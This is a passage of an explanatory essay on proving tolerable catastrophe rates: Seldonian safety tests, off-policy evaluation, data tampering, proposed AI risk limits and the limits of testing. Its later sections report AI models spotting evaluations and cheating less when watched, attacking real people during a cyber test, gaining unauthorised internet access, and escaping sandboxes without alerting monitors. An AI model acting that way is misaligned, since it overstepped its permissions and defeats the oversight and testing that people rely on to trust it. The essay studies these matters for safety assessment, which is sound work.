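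The t-test is a bad choice for rare catastrophes. It calculates the margin of error from the spread of the data. If no test episode fails, the data have no spread, so the upper bound on the failure rate is zero however few episodes were run. A policy that fails once in 1,000 episodes would pass a 100-episode test against a 10⁻⁴ target about 90% of the time, when the allowed error is 5%. Bootstrapping, which estimates the margin by repeatedly resampling the data, has the same fault, because resampling a hundred zeros gives only zeros.

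### Student grades and insulin doses

Thomas and colleagues used the t-test in their main experiments, where it was more reasonable because the quantities they limited varied from record to record. In the first experiment, they used nine entrance exams to predict the grades of 43,303 students in Brazil over their first three semesters at university. They defined undesirable behaviour as a gap of more than 0.05 grade points between the average prediction errors for men and for women, and set α to 0.05.

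Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, with a gap of 0.27 or 0.28 points on a four-point scale. Three versions of the Seldonian algorithm had gaps of 0.01 to 0.03, but their predictions were slightly less accurate overall. An ordinary method with a penalty for unfairness had a gap of 0.26 when the penalty's weight was 0.1 and 0.04 when it was 1.0. A user of that method would have had to guess the right weight, whereas the Seldonian algorithm stayed within the limit with either weight.

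The second experiment was closer to control. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before a meal, and a common formula for the dose is

dose = (blood glucose − target)/CF + carbohydrates/CR

where CF and CR are settings that differ from person to person. If the dose is too high, blood sugar can fall low enough to cause confusion, coma or death. Thomas and colleagues simulated a patient whose doctor had proposed a range for each setting. Each day used a random pair of settings from those ranges, and the algorithm could then switch to one of 27 narrower ranges. It had to be 95% confident that the switch wouldn't increase low blood sugar, measured by a score that gave more weight to severe cases.

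In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never switched to a range that increased low blood sugar. It sometimes made a change after as little as a month of data, and always did after about five months. An otherwise similar algorithm without the safety test often made low blood sugar worse when it had little data. That algorithm became about 95% safe at roughly 75 days, around the time the Seldonian algorithm started making changes frequently, so the test caused little delay.

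The patient did spend more time with high blood sugar, which Thomas and colleagues had not set the algorithm to limit. When they limited that instead, in every trial the algorithm refused to make a change. This was correct because each of the 27 ranges would have either increased high blood sugar or made control worse overall.

Researchers have since applied the same steps to other kinds of learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses them to train language models, with a safety test that bounds unsafe behaviour on held-out prompts. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) uses them for agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. It also describes a 2021 method that handles several objectives at once and returns a policy only if it is expected to do at least as well as the old one on every one of them.

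### Judging a new policy from old episodes

The insulin algorithm had to judge each narrower range using data from days when the settings came from the doctor's wider ranges. This is off-policy evaluation, which uses episodes recorded under an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. A car company could use it to assess a new driving policy before letting that policy control a car.

The method is importance sampling again, but with probabilities of actions instead of situations. Suppose the old policy brakes early at 20% of junctions and the new one would do so at 60%. Episodes with early braking earn 100 and the others earn 80. In the old records, each early-braking episode gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each of the others gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The weighted average is

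0.2 × 3 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 80 = 92

which is exactly what the new policy would earn, compared with 84 for the old one. This works only if the old policy sometimes takes every action that the new one might take, and if the developer knows the probabilities.

An episode with many decisions gets the product of the ratios for all of them:

weight = Π π_new(aₜ|sₜ)/π_old(aₜ|sₜ)

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a learning algorithm that uses these weights. The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded episodes to choose a candidate policy. It then reweights the rest to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's average return, and outputs the candidate only if the bound is at least as high as a baseline set by the user. In the experiments, the baseline was the estimated performance of the old policy.

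One test was Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The version of the algorithm with a strict bound found a safe improvement with 900 episodes, or 400 when it also limited how much the candidate policy could differ from the old one. A version that used bootstrapping and ran repeatedly needed as few as 50. At most 0.6% of the policies declared safe on this problem were worse than the baseline, compared with the 5% allowed. No such errors occurred in a small grid puzzle or in a simulation of online advertising.

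### Why long episodes make the weights unstable

Multiplying many ratios together produces a few very large weights and many tiny ones. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, while the new policy chooses the first action 60% of the time. Each ratio is then 1.2 or 0.8. The average weight is always 1, but the average squared weight is 1.04 raised to the power of the number of steps. This average squared weight roughly determines how many recorded episodes are worth one fresh episode.

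| Decisions per episode | Typical weight | Recorded episodes worth one fresh episode |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.66 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 10¹⁷ |

With 1,000 decisions per episode, as in the 100-second driving episodes used earlier, almost every recorded episode has a weight near zero. The estimate will nearly always be far too low, because the rare episodes with huge weights won't be in the data.

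Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, measured the problem on a version of Mountain Car with only 20 decisions per episode. The return was always between 0 and 1, but a weighted return could in theory exceed a billion. A ratio of about 2.9 at every step is enough to produce one that large. The largest weighted return in 100,000 episodes was 316.

Hoeffding's inequality depends on the largest possible weighted return, so its 95% lower bound on the average return was −5,831,000. The empirical Bernstein bound was −129,703. Neither bound is useful, because the return can't be negative. Thomas and colleagues then capped the weighted returns at a threshold chosen using a twentieth of the data, and got a lower bound of 0.154, close to the sample average of 0.191. Capping can only lower the average, so the lower bound remains valid.

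Even with this improvement, it takes a lot of data to show a small gain. In a simulation based on a large company's website, the new advertising policy got 0.086 clicks per 20-step episode and the old one 0.0765. Showing that the new policy was better took two million episodes.

Other methods are designed to avoid multiplying so many ratios. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) leaves out decisions made in states that don't affect the return. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) compares how often the two policies reach each state, and the main term in its error bound grows with the square of the episode's length instead of exponentially. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) learns a model of the environment and needs far less data, but its bounds are only approximate. The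 insulin algorithm avoided the product because it chose one pair of settings for the whole day, so a day's weight was 4 if its settings fell within the narrower range and 0 otherwise.

Rare catastrophes make off-policy evaluation harder. Capping keeps a lower bound on return valid, but it would also lower an estimated failure rate, making the policy look safer than it is. The developer can instead score each safe episode as 1 and put a lower bound on the probability of safety. But for a target failure rate of 10⁻⁴, that bound has to reach 0.9999, and capping can easily lower it by more than the 0.0001 available.

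A simpler bound applies when the old policy has no recorded catastrophes. If no episode's weight can exceed W, the new policy's catastrophe rate is at most W times the old one's. If a new driving policy never makes any action more than 1.001 times as likely as before, then over 1,000 decisions W is 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.7, and the developer needs about 81,000 failure-free recorded episodes to support a rate of 10⁻⁴. If the limit is 1.01, W is about 21,000 and the requirement rises to 630 million. Testing the new policy directly takes 30,000 episodes, so the old records are a poor substitute for direct testing unless the change is tiny.

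### An error rate for the algorithm is not a crash rate

The confidence error α limits how often the algorithm returns an unacceptable policy. It doesn't limit how often a returned policy crashes, unless the user defines g that way. In the insulin study, g compared the new settings with the old ones, so the algorithm could have met its guarantee with dangerous settings if the doctor's had been just as dangerous. For a car, the equivalent would be

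g = new policy's crash rate − old policy's crash rate

If the old policy crashes once in 1,000 episodes, the new one may do the same. To impose a target rate, the user has to write

g = new policy's crash rate − p*

Thomas and colleagues give an example of this kind, a tumour classifier that may miss at most 0.1% of malignant tumours. *SMC-ES* (2026), a method for designing control policies, defines a solution as a policy that, with confidence 1 − δ, breaks the safety constraints or earns less than a guaranteed return in at most a fraction ε of scenarios. Here δ is the confidence error and ε is the target rate.

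A rate per episode still has to be converted to a rate per hour. At 100 seconds per episode, a rate of 10⁻⁴ is one catastrophe about every 280 hours. Meeting the EU's indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would require a rate of 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ per episode. The safety test would then need about 1.1 billion failure-free episodes with the exact bound, or about 2 × 10¹⁷ with Hoeffding's inequality.

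As with any test, the 5% is a share of all runs, including refusals, so it doesn't mean that 95% of the returned policies are safe. But badly unsafe policies rarely pass. If the test allows no failures, a policy with twice the target rate passes only 0.25% of the time.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) compares Seldonian guarantees with conformal ones, which generally control risk on average over datasets. It describes Seldonian guarantees as more conservative but more protective against the worst outcomes. It also notes that a Seldonian algorithm can't regulate a policy that someone else has already trained. A developer could still run the safety test on such a policy, but only to accept or reject it.

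### Changed conditions and tampered data

Like the tests described earlier, a Seldonian safety test assumes that future episodes resemble the recorded ones. Thomas and colleagues leave open whether better bounds could cover small differences between the training data and later use.

*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* notes that Chandak and colleagues extended the approach in 2020 to environments that change over time. A developer can also build in a margin, like the factor R in the simulator bound. If no situation becomes more than three times as common as in the test data, testing against a third of the target rate is enough, and takes 90,000 failure-free episodes instead of 30,000. Neither method helps with a situation that never appeared in the data and follows no trend.

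Tampering is a different problem, because the records no longer match what happened. *New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of security and privacy, warns that attackers could inject false data into the large datasets that these methods need. Very little tampering would be enough to make an unsafe policy look safe. A policy with three times the target rate of 10⁻⁴ would fail about nine times in 30,000 episodes, and relabelling those nine records as safe would change only 0.03% of the data.

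If the developer is sure that at most ten records could be false, the test can assume that ten failures happened. The bound for ten failures requires about 170,000 episodes with no recorded failure, nearly six times as many as before. The limit of ten has to come from secure logging or independent copies of the records, because statistics can't supply it.

Reweighted data are even more vulnerable to invented episodes, because a single one with a huge weight can dominate the average. In the Mountain Car test, one episode with the largest possible weight would have raised the average by more than 10,000. Capping weights at 100 would have limited the increase to about 0.001.

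### Retries and refusals

A developer whose algorithm returns no policy will probably collect more data and try again, and each attempt is another chance for a bad policy to pass. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* originally stated that the chance of at least one error in k runs was at most 2α. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kα. With weekly runs at α = 0.05, the bound reaches 100% after 20 weeks, so it no longer limits the risk.

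The simplest remedy is to divide α between the planned runs. For 52 runs with a total error of 5%, each test at a target of 10⁻⁴ needs about 69,000 failure-free episodes instead of 30,000. Each test also needs fresh data, so the total is 3.6 million episodes a year. If the number of runs isn't known in advance, Thomas and colleagues suggest confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every point as data arrive, so repeated checks don't raise the error.

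Reusing test data saves episodes but weakens the guarantee. The repeated version of the 2015 algorithm reused test data in its experiments, so old test episodes could influence which candidate it tested next. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover this reuse, but expected the effect to be small.

Retraining, the usual answer to changing conditions, makes the problem of retries worse because each run has its own chance of an error. According to the 2015 paper, companies commonly retrain their advertising policies every day to keep up with changes in behaviour, which means 365 runs a year.

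The opposite complaint is that the algorithm will refuse too often to be useful. An algorithm that always refuses meets the definition. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an early version of the 2019 paper, argues that such an algorithm would score badly on usefulness, so designers have a reason to look for one that refuses less. Better bounds help, and can reduce the number of episodes needed from 150 million to 30,000. But even with the exact bound, a test that allows no failures rejects about a quarter of policies that are ten times safer than required.

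Refusal works best when the user has an existing policy to fall back on, such as a doctor's current settings or the previous version of a car's software. A company without an earlier version would have to delay its launch. If the existing policy misses the target, refusal leaves it in use, even though the definition counts every refusal as acceptable.

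## What tolerable rates have been proposed for advanced AI?

Every method described so far needs somebody to supply the target rate. Regulators have done this for aircraft and trains, but the figures for advanced AI come mostly from researchers. Advanced AI here means general-purpose systems, such as the models behind today's chatbots, and their more capable successors. The catastrophes considered include engineered pandemics, loss of control (where humans can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down) and, at worst, human extinction.

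The best-known figure comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of Plaut's co-authors. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), he asks AI companies for proof that they can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in 100 million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements".

### What nuclear regulators allow

The US limit for reactors is much looser than that. A reactor design must have an expected frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 years, according to *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024). In core damage, the fuel overheats and starts to break down. This doesn't always harm the public, because the building around the reactor may contain the radioactive material. Regulators therefore set a stricter limit for a large release. *Upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk*, a compilation of safety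 limits on the forum LessWrong, lists both limits.

| Country | Core damage, per year | Large release, per year |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Japan | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Canada | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Finland | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| France, Russia | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |

British rules also limit the risk to a single person. A member of the public may not face a risk of death above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year, and a risk below 10⁻⁶ is "broadly acceptable" (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). Between those levels, the usual British rule is to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

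The meltdown risk that Russell starts from differs between sources. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), a press interview, it is one in ten million per year, and Russell derives from it an extinction limit of one in 100 million to one in a billion. An account by the columnist Koch gives the meltdown risk as one in a million. Both meltdown figures are far stricter than the American limit on core damage. Tightening that limit by the same factor of 10 to 100 would have given an extinction limit between one in 100,000 and one in a million.

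### One in 100,000, but per what?

Wasil and colleagues give a figure in that range. They propose that a regulator name the categories of risk and set a limit for each, and that a developer must show its work stays below every limit. They call this "affirmative safety" because the burden of proof is on the developer. Their limits, which they stress are only illustrations, are one in 100,000 for widespread loss of control and for AI-enabled biological weapons, one in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and one in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power.

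The example limits have no exposure unit, so the total risk they allow is unclear. If one in 100,000 is an annual limit for each developer, twelve developers at the limit would together create a risk of about 1.2 in 10,000 per year. If it applies to each new model, the total depends on how many models the companies release. American rocket regulators dealt with a similar problem by replacing separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three launch hazards with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined.

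Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants companies to calculate the risk but doesn't name a tolerable level. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) describes his "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, which he puts at 90%. It is named after Arthur Compton, who approved the first nuclear test after calculating the odds that it would set off a runaway fusion reaction. The Guardian gives those odds as slightly less than one in three million. Other accounts of the same interview with Compton give three in a million, which is nine times higher. Both figures are for a single test, not a year of operation.

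### More people and more years

A limit on the risk to each person doesn't get stricter as more people are exposed. If an event would kill everyone, each person's risk equals the probability of the event, so a 10⁻⁶ chance of extinction per year would count as "broadly acceptable" under the British rule. With eight billion people alive, that would amount to an average of 8,000 deaths a year.

Many regulators therefore set a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 10⁻⁶ per year, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 10⁻¹¹, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Taking the looser figure and holding the average number of deaths constant gives

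limit for N deaths = 10⁻⁶ × 1,000/N

The limit is 10⁻⁹ per year for a catastrophe that kills a million people, and about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ per year, or once in eight trillion years, for one that kills eight billion.

A small annual risk also adds up over the years. At 10⁻⁴ a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁰⁰, or about 1%.

The next table treats each figure as an annual probability of extinction, although several of them were meant for something else.

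| Annual probability | Source of the figure | Chance over a century | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | US core damage limit | 1% | 800,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | Wasil and colleagues' example, if annual | 0.1% | 80,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | British "broadly acceptable" risk to one person | 0.01% | 8,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ | Russell | 1 in a million | 80 |
| 10⁻⁹ | Russell's stricter figure | 1 in 10 million | 8 |
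| 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ | British limit for 1,000 deaths, scaled up | 1 in 80 billion | 0.001 |

Russell's limit is 10 to 100 times stricter than the one for a meltdown, but it is lenient by the standard in the last row, because extinction would kill millions of times as many people as an accident with 1,000 deaths. Koch reports a different justification, that one in 100 million is about the extinction risk from an asteroid. On that view, AI would be allowed to add about as much risk as asteroids already pose.

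### A limit that informs the decision

Koessler and colleagues think companies should set numerical limits on risk, called risk thresholds, but shouldn't base decisions on them alone. They would use risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, which are abilities that trigger extra safeguards once a model has them. Tests can detect an ability much more reliably than anyone can estimate the probability of a disaster.

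Suppose a regulator lets a model add at most one in 10,000 to the annual chance of a biological attack, and analysts think there is a one in 50 chance each year that a terrorist group tries to use the model for one. The model may then raise such a group's chance of success by

0.0001 ÷ 0.02 = 0.5 percentage points

The company would find the level of biological skill at which a model helps by more than that, and require safeguards for models at or above this capability threshold. But if the true chance of an attempt is one in five, a model just below the threshold adds ten times the permitted risk. Errors of this size are likely, because there is little data on past incidents and the worst events are the rarest. Koessler and colleagues therefore want expert judgment and other considerations to count as well, at least until risk estimates improve.

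They still see advantages in writing the number down. A company that sets its limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But it can still underestimate its risk to stay within the limit, so regulators may have to check the estimates or make their own.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, are more cautious about numbers. They decline to give definitive likelihoods because estimates for unprecedented disasters may span too broad a range to suggest a clear line. They recommend wide safety margins and thresholds set jointly by many parties, and they prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds now to better ones later. Their list of intolerable risks is longer than most and includes mass discrimination and economic disruption.

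### How the limits compare with published estimates

Several prominent people in AI have put the risk far above any of these limits. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates of 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the risk at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, calls any number a wild guess and considers the danger much smaller than that of a nuclear holocaust.

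These figures are hard to compare because some people mean extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Most also come without a time period, but Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is about 1.05% a year, roughly 100 times the American limit on core damage and a million times Russell's limit for AI.

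In the 2025 interview, Russell himself makes a milder comparison, saying that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow", which implies a current risk of about 0.1% per year. A 10% risk spread over a century would give that figure.

None of these estimates is a measurement. In *Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the policy analyst Dean Ball gave a figure of 0.01% while debating Tegmark, and later said he had made it up on the spot. Even 0.01% is as much risk as Russell's limit would allow over 10,000 years. Someone who accepts that limit can therefore conclude that the risk is too high without sharing Hinton's pessimism, if they doubt that anyone can justify a figure thousands of times lower than Ball's.

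### What companies and governments have adopted

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria taken largely from older high-risk industries. None of the twelve stated its tolerance as a severity combined with a probability, and all scored below 25% on defining a tolerance.

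A numerical limit needs both a severity of harm and an acceptable probability, and some companies have specified only the severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but gave no tolerance for loss of control. Meta listed outcomes that it must strive to prevent. Google DeepMind described its thresholds for misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) as exploratory and attached no acceptance criteria to them.

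OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed themselves to judge a risk by how much they add to the risk competitors have already created. Anthropic's policy said that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had released similar capabilities without them, because its own contribution would then be small. Koessler and colleagues had warned about this kind of baseline. If every company treats the risk from its rivals as part of the background, each can call its own contribution small while the total risk keeps growing.

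Stelling and colleagues graded the companies' written commitments, not their conduct, and a company could be more careful in practice than its policy requires. Their organisation, SaferAI, had also helped the Emirati company G42 write its policy, which ranked third overall among the twelve.

The law so far lets companies choose the tolerable rate. The EU's AI Act requires safety measures in proportion to the severity and probability of the risk. A developer can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give regulators a safety framework. The code's second draft, which Raman and colleagues quote, asked developers to state when they would halt work because they couldn't keep risk "below an unacceptable level". Each developer would still have to decide what level was unacceptable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and the state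 can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer doesn't publish a maximum probability, though, it can't be found to have exceeded one.

In 2026, Russell appealed to governments to set acceptable levels for each type of consequence, as NDTV reported, but AI companies were retreating from their safety pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported on a July assessment of nine companies, in which existential safety was the weakest category. The assessors judged existing measures inadequate to stop a sufficiently capable system from escaping human control. They are not neutral, since the institute behind the grades campaigns for strong action on AI and Russell sits on its panel. But Hubinger, speaking from inside the industry, similarly said in September that Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence,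 meaning AI far more capable than any human.

### Should anyone accept a risk of extinction?

One objection to all these numbers is that nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's life. People can't opt out of extinction the way they can refuse to ride in a robotaxi, and there would be no second attempt. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, another version of the LessWrong compilation, comes close to this view. It argues that we face no looming threat that only superintelligence could avert, so the tolerable risk should be considerably lower than for a collapsing skyscraper.

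A limit of exactly zero would amount to a permanent ban, because no evidence could meet it. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence only until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. Public support is a rough substitute for the consent of eight billion people, which nobody can collect, although a majority can't consent for those who refuse.

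Ball's objection to a ban is that it would also forgo enormous benefits, since a system that solved long-standing problems in science might fall under any legal definition of superintelligence. Suppose advanced AI would save a million lives a year. Counting only people alive today, that would balance an annual extinction risk of

1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴

This is more than 12,000 times Russell's limit. The calculation is less favourable to AI than it looks, because it ignores future generations and assumes that the lives can't be saved any other way. Tegmark argues that narrower, controllable AI tools could deliver most of the medical progress while superintelligence is delayed. If he is right, the only benefit to weigh against the risk is what superintelligence would add to that progress, or what people would lose by getting it later.

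Regulators have little experience with such calculations for AI. Koessler and colleagues describe how shipping regulators adopted aviation's ratio of benefit to deaths, using company revenue as the measure of benefit. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery and would count sales that do society no good as benefits.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, are more worried about who sets the limit. They argue that AI developers have adopted terms such as "safety case" without the agreed risk limits that gave them meaning, so systems unfit for military or other critical use can acquire "a veneer of safety". They contrast this with the view of Chauncey Starr, a founder of nuclear risk analysis, who thought that in a democracy engineers should quantify a risk and the public's representatives should decide whether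 to accept it. Starr proposed an upper bound of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year for nuclear power, but as a recommendation for society to consider.

Khlaaf and Myers West regard extinction from AI as speculative and think that talk of it and of an arms race with China has helped developers justify weaker standards. Russell considers the danger real, but all three agree that developers shouldn't choose the limit themselves. Commercial pressure supports their position, because it gives developers a reason to choose a limit they already meet. Russell told Fortune (2026) that the heads of the main AI companies each want to "disarm" but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them.

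## Could a tolerable rate be demonstrated for AI whose failure is irreversible?

If a government adopted Russell's limit of one loss of control in 100 million years, demonstrating it by running without failure would take 300 million years, by the rule of three. The evidence would have to come from something other than a record of operation.

Chatbots came into wide use only about four years ago, and no AI system has caused a global catastrophe since. If catastrophes happened at an average rate of 0.75 a year, four years would pass without one only 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence this record rules out only rates above 0.75 a year. Even this overstates the evidence, because the chatbots of 2023 could not have done much global harm however badly they behaved.

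### Can survivors learn from having survived?

Some philosophers think even this bound is too strong. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody is left to record it, so anyone who exists to read the record is certain to find it clean, whether the true rate is once in a billion years or once every two years. Evidence that is equally likely under every hypothesis can't favour any of them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom made an argument of this kind about asteroids and other natural disasters in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). They warned that the geological record understates the frequency of events that would have left no humans to study it.

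Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that there is no such bias. Russian roulette shows why someone might agree. Suppose a player's revolver is equally likely to be empty or to have bullets in five of its six chambers, and the player spins the cylinder before each shot. A player with a loaded gun would survive three shots only once in 216 games, so a player who has survived three should be more than 99% sure that the gun is empty. The selection argument would leave the player at 50%, because a dead player couldn't have asked the question.

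On AI, the critics seem to have the better case. Everyone who reads the four-year record was alive when it began and could have made a prediction then that a high rate would probably have falsified. The argument they criticize also covers only extinction, because a disaster that killed a hundred million people would leave plenty of witnesses. But even if the critics are right, a bound of 0.75 a year is useless for setting policy.

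### When a model notices the test

Failure-free testing also assumes that the trials resemble later use. A language model can often tell from its instructions that it is being tested, and may then behave differently. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

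If the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, only the 4% of runs in which it doesn't suspect one provide evidence. Supporting a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per run then takes 750,000 runs without a failure instead of 30,000. The runs in that 4% would also have to be typical of real use, which is doubtful if they are the dullest ones.

Requiring 25 times as many runs may be too pessimistic, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a narrower measure from Anthropic, based on the model's internal workings. Test awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. If 43% of the runs were worthless, the test would need about 53,000. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of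 how the awareness changes behaviour, not even whether it makes the model act better or worse.

A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour substantially. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with a tempting shortcut and sometimes added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while Fable 5.1 cheated in 53% instead of 57%. peralice calls the work very tentative. Fable 5.2 also still cheated on a different task with exploitable flaws.

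The ratio of five probably doesn't hold for the behaviour that matters most. If it held generally, testers could correct for it by multiplying their measured rate by five, as with the simulator bound. But Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model that can deceive and spot tests may appear harmless during evaluation and act differently once deployed. Multiplying the measured rate by any finite ratio wouldn't correct for a failure that never happens in a test.

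Awareness can also distort results in the other direction. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, without a valid basis, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

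Testers could instead look inside the model. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving them a set of models that behave identically, some of them trained to disobey when nobody is watching, and checking whether their tools can identify the deceptive ones. This is a good test because the right answers are known. But even if the tools found all of 100 planted deceptive models, testers couldn't justify claiming a miss rate below about 3%, and the result would apply only to deception that resembles the planted kind.

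### Many copies and short lives

A popular model runs far more often than any robotaxi fleet drives, but its runs are not independent trials because the copies share faults, as Apollo Go's cars did in Wuhan. If a sentence on a web page can make the model misbehave, it can affect every copy that reads the page.

Model versions are also replaced quickly. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Paul Jones, 2026) reported on 9 September that Mythos 5.1 was out, and users were testing its successor about two months later. Two months without a catastrophe rule out only catastrophe rates above 18 a year. Older versions are a weak guide to new ones. When UK AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way, Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.6 3% of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did.

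The assumption that the model stays fixed is the only one developers could restore by choice, since nothing technical stops them from freezing a model for several years. They would still have to count exposure during training, because an irreversible failure could happen then. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that recent security incidents arose well before the models were finished, so tests of the final version could not have caught them.

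### Counting smaller failures

Lesser failures happen often enough to count. If a catastrophe normally starts with some smaller event, such as a model breaking into a computer it has no permission to use, then

catastrophe rate = rate of smaller events × chance that one becomes a catastrophe

Anthropic published two counts of this kind in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* covers cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* covers the AISI test, where internet access was deliberate.

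| Transcripts searched | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | 9 in 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet | 3 in about 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| A much wider search, including training and non-cyber tests | 4 in about 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

The first and last rates differ by a factor of about 25 million, mostly because the searches counted exposure differently. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model probably had no chance to break into anything. The rate that matters is the rate in future use, when models may have internet access all day, and none of these denominators matches those conditions.

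Counts also miss events. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, which staff found while preparing files for an outside evaluator. In the wider search, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler filter had flagged, so a blind spot in Claude could affect both the behaviour and the search for it. UK AISI describes its counts of cheating as lower bounds for the same reason. Detection may also get harder. 凤凰网 reports that 45% of the escape attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out in AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, an environment meant to contain the model, succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

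The second factor in the formula, the chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe, is harder to measure. None of these 13 incidents became one. If they were a fair and independent sample, that would show with 95% confidence only that the chance is no higher than 21%. With 13 incidents a year, meeting Russell's limit would require a chance below one in a billion. The sample also isn't independent, since nine incidents come from one test and the other four from evaluations built by a single company.

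Smaller failures are much more useful for refuting a claim of safety. Nine incidents in 43 runs are enough to reject any claim that Mythos 5 rarely goes beyond its instructions in such a test. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle Challenger, whose seals had eroded on earlier flights without causing an accident. Feynman called the erosion and leaks "warnings that something is wrong", and was not reassured that those flights had survived.

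### Forecasting rare outputs

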